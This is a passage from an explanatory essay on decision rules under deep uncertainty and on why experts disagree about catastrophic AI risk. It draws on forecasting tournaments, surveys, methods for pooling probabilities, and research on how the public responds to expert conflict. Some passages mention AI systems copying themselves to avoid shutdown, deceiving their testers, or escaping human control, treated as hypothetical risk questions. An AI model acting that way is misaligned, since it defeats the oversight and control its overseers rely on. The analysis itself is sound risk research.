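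The calculation works only if growth stays below the discount rate. Otherwise the future has infinite value, so the model does not work for the 10 per cent growth that Jones considers. The model also assumes that people care only about average outcomes and that they learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this last assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

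Gans disagrees about how people learn what a technology will do. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that some effects, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess before people use it in real markets. He argues that slowing its release makes little sense if people can withdraw it or repair the damage later, because the delay also holds back the evidence. He accepts that this argument is weaker if release is irreversible, since people may then discover a problem they can no longer fix. Which side is right therefore depends on the harm. Job losses may become visible only through use, whereas a laboratory test might reveal that a system can help someone make a weapon.

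Businesses may adopt a technology too early even if waiting is best for everyone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this happens when a company would bear only part of the damage. The industries that could do the most harm may even be among the first to use it, if most of that harm falls on other people.

### Robust decision-making

Lempert and colleagues, who defined deep uncertainty, recommend *robust decision-making*, which means looking for policies that work reasonably well in many plausible futures instead of the best policy for one predicted future. Analysts often compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available choice would have been. The table shows the regret for each option in the worked decision when refusing could lead to the other disaster, assuming that the disaster cannot strike during the study.

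| Future | Release | Refuse | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe technology, no other disaster | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Safe technology, other disaster | 0 | 1,100 | 10 |
| Harmful technology, no other disaster | 500 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmful technology, other disaster | 0 | 500 | 510 |

A simple rule would be to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. That option is immediate release, with a maximum regret of 500 against 510 for studying first, even though studying first has a much higher expected value. Robust decision-making is more useful if the analyst asks when each option fails. Immediate release fails if the technology is harmful and no other disaster occurs, and the chance of this is 9.5 per cent. Studying first fails only if the technology is harmful and the other disaster does occur, and the chance of this is 0.5 per cent. Even someone who distrusted both percentages might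 be confident that the second was much smaller.

Knowing how a policy fails can also help people improve it. Suppose the government could buy a separate defence against the other disaster for 20, and did so only if the study showed that the technology was harmful. Studying first would then never have a regret above 30, and its expected value would rise from 75 to 78. None of the original options included this defence, and people arguing over whether to release or refuse the technology might never have thought of it.

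The method's main weakness is that analysts can test only the futures they think of. Twenty uncertain factors with three possible values each produce about 3.5 billion combinations, and Pilditch identifies this rapid growth in combinations as one of the basic difficulties of reasoning under uncertainty. Testing a large sample of futures can reveal weaknesses in a plan but cannot prove it safe. If the loss has no known limit, neither does the regret, so people must also decide how bad an outcome they are willing to accept.

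### Signs of misuse

Each rule replaces some of the information needed to calculate an expected value with a different judgment, and people can bias the result by judging badly.

| Rule | What people need to know | Sign of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A realistic worst case for every option, including refusal | They list the dangers of only one option |
| Precaution against ruin | Whether the harm could spread everywhere and be permanent | They describe local or repairable harm as ruin |
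| Kelly criterion | The odds, the payoffs and the share of everything at stake | They present invented odds as evidence |
| Proactionary principle | The cost of delay, and who would bear the harm | They demand proof that only a disaster could provide |
| Price's rule | The rough size of the loss and an upper limit on its probability | They describe a bigger disaster whenever someone questions the odds |
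| Waiting or gradual adoption | What they will learn, when, and whether they can still reverse course | They cannot name a result that would end the delay or stop the release |
| Robust decision-making | A wide range of futures and a standard for an acceptable result | They leave out the futures in which their preferred policy fails |

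## What expert disagreement does and does not tell a decision-maker

Several of these decision rules require at least a rough probability of disaster, and a government that lacks one will usually ask experts. Their answers about advanced AI differ widely. In a talk on why they differ, Nielsen quotes Yoshua Bengio, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at around 20 per cent, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who compares worrying about extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A decision-maker needs to know what the experts disagree about before using their answers.

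### Diagnosing a disagreement

| Subject of the disagreement | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Can current AI systems copy themselves to other computers? | A test |
| Models | Does disaster need many failures, or does safety need many successes? | Separate forecasts for each step |
| Definitions | Does "catastrophe" mean a million deaths or extinction? | Asking everyone the same precise question |
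| Values | Do the lives of future people count? | Reporting the answer on each view |
| Who counts as an expert | Should governments ask people who build AI, study its dangers or forecast well? | Comparing track records, where they exist |

It makes sense to check definitions first, because this takes very little effort. If one expert says 15 per cent and another says 1 per cent, they may agree about the future but be estimating the probability of different events.

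Disagreements about models are harder to spot, since two experts can accept the same numbers and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose six independent things each have a 50 per cent chance of going wrong. If a catastrophe requires all six to go wrong, the risk is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If survival requires all six to go right, the risk is about 98.4 per cent.

The choice of experts also affects the answer. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, which may raise the experts' figure. But most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, so it is weak evidence of their accuracy over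 80 years.

### Sceptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, then brought together 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

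Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

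| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement overstates the effect of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, which was in the news after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent. The most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group finished almost in agreement, at 2 and 2.4 per cent, which the medians do not show.

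Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned group replied that survival also requires many things to go right, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as *alignment*.

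*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a proof by Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge among them. People rarely start from the same beliefs, and the participants in this debate did not. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

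The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would be most likely to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 per cent chance. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

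A sceptic about a risk must think a large change of mind unlikely, even if evidence could produce one. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent must, to be consistent, see at most a 1 in 10 chance of later putting it at 1 per cent or higher, because a 1 in 10 chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent.

Some popular subjects of debate were useless as cruxes. Whether AI would speed up economic growth by 2030, for example, made no difference to the median member of either group. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. The concerned group cared more about whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Its median estimate would be 6 per cent if they did and 32 per cent if they did not. People may reasonably learn from peers they trust, but this means that the opinions of a group's 11 members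 are not fully independent.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. A decision-maker who sees only the risk estimates for 2100 could wrongly conclude that the sceptics consider AI safe.

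The two groups still disagreed when catastrophe was strictly defined. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1 per cent among sceptics and 32 per cent in the more worried group. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance should prompt the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. That is a good argument for acting in either case, but a less convincing guide to how much to give up. With eight billion people, the expected deaths are at least 48 million at 1 per cent and 1.2 billion at 25 per cent.

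The researchers chose these twenty-two people because they disagreed, so the group cannot represent all experts. The lack of change in their views is fairly normal, though. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents reported whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

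### What larger surveys measure

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

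The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 AI risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. That estimate fell to 12 per cent when the panel assumed that organisations and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

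The Delphi experts were answering a very different question from the concerned group, although their figures look higher than even that group's 20 per cent, which covered 77 years. The Delphi experts' "catastrophic" level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democracy and privacy. Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion of damage. The MIT project's website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives this definition, but a politician who remembers only the headline could easily imagine something close to extinction. Earlier tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and their probabilities for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

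A panel average can also hide disagreement. An average of 20 per cent could mean that everyone said 20 per cent, or that a fifth of the panel said 90 per cent and the rest said 2.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The margin of error around the 21.5 per cent average, from 16.9 to 26.4, reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

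Experts' disputes about who is exposed to a risk were mostly factual, so better evidence could settle them, but their disputes about who is responsible for reducing it were mostly about values. For instance, they disagreed about how much to blame a company that supplies computing power to a developer whose system causes harm.

The sample has limits too. The researchers invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (about 20 per cent) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Participants rated the severity of risks only in their own fields, so as few as 34 people assessed some risks. Nearly four-fifths of the sample came from Europe or North America.

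The wording of a question can change the results of even a large survey. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, so individuals may not have been inconsistent, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat either median as precise.

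### Combining 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent

A decision-maker who needs a single probability might take the average of the two final medians from the 2023 collaboration:

(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%.

Another method is to average on the scale of *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Odds of 0.25 correspond to 20 per cent, and odds of about 0.0012 to 0.12 per cent. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

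√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7 per cent. The choice between these methods can decide the policy. In Jones's model with risk aversion of 2 and no increase in lifespan, even infinite consumption would not justify a 10 per cent risk of extinction, but 10 per cent growth would justify a risk of 1.7 per cent.

The plain average is the overall probability of disaster if one of the two groups has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that group. Someone who trusts the sceptics more can give them more weight, but the average falls below 1 per cent only if the concerned group's weight is less than about 4.4 per cent.

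The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and their errors multiply the odds. Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent, and one expert's odds are ten times too high while the other's are ten times too low, so that they report about 9.2 and 0.1 per cent. The plain average of their reports is 4.6 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives the correct 1 per cent, but only because the errors are equal and opposite. If both experts' odds were ten times too low, averaging their answers by any method would not reveal the error.

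The two methods also differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose researchers find something that both groups agree multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The groups' estimates rise to about 71 and 1.2 per cent. The geometric method gives 15 per cent whether the decision-maker combines the estimates before or after the update. The plain average gives 53 per cent if they are combined first and 36 per cent if they are updated first. To remove this discrepancy, the decision-maker must also give the concerned group more weight after the discovery, because that group had considered such evidence more likely.

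Each method is vulnerable to a different kind of extreme opinion. The lowest individual estimate at the end of the project was 0.0001 per cent. If that were the sceptics' figure, the plain average would still be 10 per cent, but the geometric method would give 0.05 per cent. One person who was certain that disaster was impossible would reduce the geometric result to zero, however many others disagreed. A few very worried people can dominate the plain average, because it almost ignores differences among very low estimates.

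Whichever method the decision-maker chooses, a single number does not show how much it would be worth to find out which group is right. In the earlier worked decision, with its possible gain of 100 and loss of 500, release has an expected value of −20 at a 20 per cent risk, so the government should refuse. At a 0.12 per cent risk, the expected value is about 99, so it should release. A government that thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should also release the technology, with an expected value of about 40. If it could first learn which group was right, the expected value would rise to about 50. A report that gave only the pooled risk of 10 per cent would leave out the disagreement that makes this research worth funding.

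The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* makes a related point about disasters that require several steps. It draws on a survey of 42 people from the AI risk community, who on average put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 23.2 per cent. After accounting for the uncertainty at each step, the essay gives a headline figure of 1.6 per cent and argues that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

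Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the chance of each is either 90 or 10 per cent, but nobody knows which. Of the eight possible combinations, one gives a risk of 73 per cent, three give 8 per cent, three give 0.9 per cent and one gives 0.1 per cent. The average risk is 12.5 per cent, yet half of the combinations give a risk below 1 per cent.

This is a good reason to study which steps are likely, but anyone calculating an expected loss should still use the 12.5 per cent. The result also depends on the steps being unrelated. If all three chances are high together or low together, the average risk rises to 36.5 per cent. The concerned participants would also object to the model's structure, because they thought survival depended on a long series of successes.

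### What the disagreement might mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat expert disagreement about AI risk as a sign of an immature field in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Hinton has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this disagreement with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, they think, would almost all have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic.

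Immaturity usually makes a field safer, because people cannot build what they do not understand. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were far from making an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is an exception, since developers can train more powerful systems without understanding how they work. Their argument is a strong reason not to be reassured by expert disagreement. It supports their book's conclusion much less strongly, as they acknowledge, and the field's immaturity gives people on both sides reason to be less confident.

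In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a trustworthy probability could come from the frequency of similar events, a well-tested theory or forecasters with a proven record on such questions, and they find none of these for extinction from AI. A proven record is hard to establish because an assessor would need about 300 comparable cases to tell a forecaster who correctly says 1 per cent from one who says 1 per cent when the true probability is 0.1 per cent. Even across 300 cases, an event with a 1 per cent probability would have a 5 per cent chance of never happening.

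Their criticism applies as much to 0.12 per cent as to 20 per cent, so it cannot justify acting as if the risk were zero. It better supports robust decision-making. But a government that sets the numbers aside must still decide how much cost or delay to accept, and that decision will imply a view of the risk.

Nielsen suggests that the two sides often have different dangers in mind. Many sceptics dismiss extinction altogether because they find it implausible that an AI system would escape human control. He thinks the more basic danger is the power that very capable AI would give whoever or whatever used it. A cult that wanted to end the world, for example, might ask an AI system to design a virus. Someone who doubts that AI would escape human control still has reason to fear this.

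The 2023 collaboration supports him in part. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' included some about the development of lethal technologies. But if such technologies appeared likely by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.75 per cent, against 25 per cent for the concerned group. So most of the gap would remain even when both sides were considering the same danger.

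Nielsen also attributes the disagreement to different standards of proof. Some people want direct evidence that a catastrophe is developing, while he and others are willing to act on simple models and informal arguments. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether carbon dioxide from human activity could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen warns that AI may be harder to predict than the climate, because nobody can foresee what a system far more intelligent than people would do.

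Experts' financial interests are worth disclosing, but they do not show which side is right. A simpler explanation for the disagreement is self-interest, since sceptics may want to profit from AI and people who warn about it may want attention or funding. Nielsen considers this too glib, because many worried researchers have given up much higher pay and sceptics also want to stay alive.

### When experts agree and are wrong

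Experts who disagree can also all be wrong. In 2009 and 2010, researchers asked seven energy experts how much solar electricity would cost in 2030, and each gave a full range of possible prices with probabilities. By 2019 the price had already fallen to between 3.2 and 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The seven ranges differed, but the risk analyst Granger Morgan points out that none included a price that low.

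Other experts besides those seven have also forecast poorly. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that past reviews found many expert forecasts of technology inaccurate and seriously overconfident. When Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked predictions for 2019 across several energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, statistical models did better than experts, although both underestimated progress in almost every case. One such model, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used prices from 1977 to 2009 to predict 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for household solar systems in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Household systems generally cost more than large solar farms, so the comparison with the experts is only rough.

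Even careful measurement can produce false confidence. Morgan shows that for more than two decades the margins of error around physicists' recommended value for the speed of light did not include the best current value. He also reports on 21 studies in which people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. The ranges were consistently too narrow, so more than 2 per cent of the right answers fell outside them.

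Agreement is weak evidence when experts rely on the same data or on one another. Suppose each expert's estimate is equally uncertain, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The average of *n* estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, seven experts are worth 1.75 independent experts, and 272 are worth just under two. Finding one well-informed person who uses different evidence may therefore be more useful than adding another hundred who use the same evidence.

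Even so, non-experts are not a better source. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that experts were overconfident, since fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that should have contained 75 per cent of them. But laypeople, including those good with numbers, were less accurate and even more overconfident. The direction of experts' errors is also hard to predict. Most underestimated COVID-19, but experts had overestimated the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

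Asking experts narrower questions can help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than predicting costs. Analysts then use past data on similar technologies to convert the ratings into a forecast. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

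For AI, experts could similarly judge whether a system can copy itself, deceive its testers or help someone make a weapon. Converting those judgments into a probability of catastrophe is difficult because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to learn how the two are related. When the evidence is too poor for defensible probabilities, Morgan recommends giving orders of magnitude and upper and lower bounds. As with Weitzman's floor on consumption, a rough range is enough to choose a policy if the same policy is best at both ends.

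## How the public reacts when experts disagree

Most people who hear that experts disagree about a technology cannot check the arguments themselves. They have to decide how far to trust the experts, how worried to be and what to ask of their government. Psychologists and economists have studied these reactions in many experiments, though mostly about bets, insurance and climate change rather than AI.

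### Unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, described two urns that each hold 100 balls. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. You choose an urn and a colour, and win a prize if you draw a ball of that colour. Most people choose the urn with known odds, although the other gives you the same chance of winning if you pick your colour by tossing a coin. If the second urn contains *n* red balls, that chance is the average of *n*/100 and (100 − *n*)/100, which is always one half.

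Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg proposed the urns only as a thought experiment, as the review *Ambiguity aversion* explains, but researchers have since run hundreds of real versions. People who learn about the paradox still show the preference, though less strongly, according to *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*.

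Some of the aversion to unknown odds may be a sensible suspicion of people who know more. In most experiments, somebody knows what is in the urn with unknown odds. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* describes a version in which nobody knew, and participants then preferred the unknown odds. AI developers know more about their systems than the public does, so some public wariness would be reasonable even if unknown odds bothered nobody.

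The aversion is also less general than many economists have assumed. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, gave more than 500 people a choice between drawing a coloured chip from a bag with known contents and drawing one from a bag with unknown contents. Some people had a 50 or 10 per cent chance of winning €20, and others had the same chances of losing €20. People avoided the unknown bag when they had a 50 per cent chance of winning. When they faced a loss, or had only a 10 per cent chance of winning, they were indifferent or preferred the unknown bag. A possible disaster is usually an unlikely loss, so unknown odds alone may not turn people against a technology. But the participants were risking only €20 that the experimenters had just given them, and people may not respond the same way when their lives are at risk.

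### Vague experts and conflicting experts

Two experts can leave the odds unknown by agreeing on a wide range or by giving precise figures that contradict each other. Three studies in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people generally preferred sources who were vague but agreed, and considered conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggested that conflict makes people suspect that one source is incompetent or dishonest. When sources conflict, people also have to disagree with at least one of them.

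Gajdos and Vergnaud report in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* that his participants were students who read verbal statements. The preference also depended on the stakes. It was strong when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when the outcome was bad, and they preferred conflict when a bad outcome was very likely. Perhaps they liked having one source who offered some hope.

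In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 100 American and British adults to imagine four choices, such as whether to buy a new medicine. Some read that two bloggers both put the chance of success at between 30 and 70 per cent. Others read that one blogger said 30 per cent and the other said 70. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the vague bloggers' credibility at 41 on average and the conflicting bloggers' at 24. They valued the uncertain option as much as a known 45 per cent chance of success when the bloggers were vague, but only as much as a known 38 per cent chance when the bloggers conflicted.

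Researchers often express such a difference as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary. For the medicine, *d* was 0.84 for credibility and 0.64 for preference. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.84 means about 80 per cent of the higher group score above the lower group's average.

In a second experiment, with 195 people, Zhu and colleagues described some of the sources as doctors and others as politicians. Conflict reduced the credibility of both, from 62 to 51 for doctors and from 41 to 26 for politicians. Doctors who contradicted each other were still about twice as credible as politicians who did. The 36 per cent of participants who did not mark down conflicting sources tended to be more trusting in general.

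Professionals who price risks also react to uncertainty. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) found that 78 French actuaries set higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and higher still when the uncertainty came from experts disagreeing. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) gave 80 American insurers two firms' estimates of the probability of a fire, flood or hurricane that would cost $100,000, and asked them to price a one-year policy against it.

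| What the two firms said | Average premium | Median premium |
|---|---|---|
| Both said 1 per cent | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both said 0.5 to 2 per cent | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One said 0.5 per cent, the other 2 per cent | $1,668 | $1,925 |

The averages (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers) rose by 25 and 30 per cent. An insurer who took the midpoint of 0.5 and 2 per cent, which is 1.25 per cent, would expect to lose $1,250 instead of $1,000. That is also 25 per cent more, so the increase in the averages may not show any dislike of ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but used $1,125 instead of $1,250. The medians are better evidence of aversion to ambiguity. The median insurer charged exactly the expected loss when the firms agreed on 1 per cent, 20 per cent more than $1,250 when they agreed on a range, and 54 per cent more than $1,250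 when they conflicted.

On average, insurers charged only 4.5 per cent more when the firms disagreed than when they were vague, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For fires, insurers charged about 8 per cent less when the firms disagreed.

When the firms agreed on a precise probability of fire, every insurer thought them competent, but when they conflicted, only 60 per cent did. For hurricanes, the share was 66 per cent when the firms agreed and 69 per cent when they conflicted, and 52 per cent of insurers thought it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure. Disagreement seems to damage trust mainly where people expect experts to agree. If people knew how little anyone can predict about AI, they might therefore forgive AI experts for disagreeing.

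People also seem to notice conflict most when they can compare it with vagueness. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes an experiment in which participants overwhelmingly avoided conflicting estimates when the alternative was an equivalent vague one, but treated the two alike when the alternative to either was a small but certain reward. Someone who hears only the range of estimates for a risk may react in much the same way whether or not the experts disagree.

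### Dread and unfamiliarity

The experiments with urns and premiums varied the odds but kept the harm fixed. To study how the kind of harm affects people's fears, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas, on qualities such as whether the victims have any control. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reported that most of these qualities fell into two groups. *Dread* covers harm that people find frightening, uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. *Unfamiliarity* covers harm that is new, delayed, invisible or poorly understood by science.

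The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while 15 risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, compared with between 0.5 and 0.62 for the lay groups.

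The lay groups had some reason for their judgments. Yearly deaths are a good measure of a bounded risk with a long record, but a poor one for a hazard whose worst case has not happened yet. Slovic also noticed that people treat an accident with an unfamiliar technology as a sign of what may follow. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody at the time but cost the nuclear industry enormously, whereas a train crash with many deaths may change very little.

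His results explain differences between hazards better than differences between people. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that the strong correlations came from averaging many people's answers, and that the same qualities explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals.

Visible disagreement among experts probably makes a technology seem less familiar, because people take it as a sign that scientists do not understand the risk. It does not necessarily increase dread, which for AI may depend more on whether people picture a chatbot that makes mistakes or a machine that nobody can switch off.

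### Whether a consensus changes support for policy

In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen varied how much scientific agreement about 1,000 Americans heard of before giving their views on an environmental policy. Even a modest amount of dissent reduced support for the policy. If that result holds generally, a small group of sceptics can have a large political effect without persuading anyone that they are right.

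Other researchers have tried to raise support by telling people about a consensus. Sander van der Linden and his colleagues propose in their *gateway belief model* that people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, and that these beliefs then increase their support for action. In a 2015 experiment with 1,104 Americans, the researchers told people that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of the scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their support for action rose much less.

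Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data and argued that support had not clearly risen more among people who read the message than in the comparison group, who read nothing about the consensus. Van der Linden and his colleagues replied that the model predicts the message will affect support indirectly, by changing beliefs, and found the same pattern in a later sample of 6,301 people.

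Larger studies suggest that both sides were partly right. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on contested science. Hearing about a consensus had a moderate effect on how much agreement people perceived (0.55 on a scale almost identical to *d*) and a small effect on what they believed about the facts (0.12). A 2024 paper by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested the standard message about climate scientists on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message had a *d* of 0.47 for perceived agreement and 0.06 for belief in climate change, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. A *d* of 0.06 means that about 52 per cent of those who read the message scored above the average of those who did not.

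These small effects do not necessarily contradict Aklin and Urpelainen. Most participants had heard about climate change for decades before the experiments, so one more sentence was unlikely to change their politics. Dissent may matter more when an issue is new and people have few opinions to defend.

### Doubt produced on purpose

An industry that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to pay for dissent if dissent weakens support for regulation. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused the disease and promised to pay for research. Their research council then funded scientists, many of whom studied other possible causes of cancer. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the aim in a 1969 memo: "Doubt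 is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

Outsiders could not easily recognise this from the arguments alone, because "we need more research" is often true. The best evidence came from internal files showing that the companies privately accepted much of what they publicly disputed. A second sign was that no result ever satisfied them. In a genuine dispute, people can usually name evidence that would change their minds, as both the sceptics and the concerned participants did in the 2023 forecasting project on AI.

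Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and also found what looks like a real difference of opinion between two camps, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and one that regards it as an uncontrollable agent. Many of the experts did not know specific concepts from AI safety research, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. These findings do not rule out manufactured doubt, since a company that wants to delay regulation can publicise an existing dispute instead of inventing one.

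### What the public thinks about AI

The American public is more pessimistic about AI than AI experts are. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published a comparison in April 2025. It found that 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts. In another Pew survey, from June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned.

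The two groups largely agree about regulation. In Pew's comparison, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier polls, most of which also found majorities in favour of regulation. And 78 per cent of Field's experts, probably including many in the "controllable tool" camp, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

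People can give a high estimate of a danger and still doubt it considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a talk at Harvard University. On average, they put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent afterwards, but rated their confidence at only 2.7 out of 5. People who choose to attend such a talk are likely to be unusually worried, so these figures are little evidence of what the wider public thinks. The talk also made a case for concern, so the increase doesn't show how people react to a dispute.

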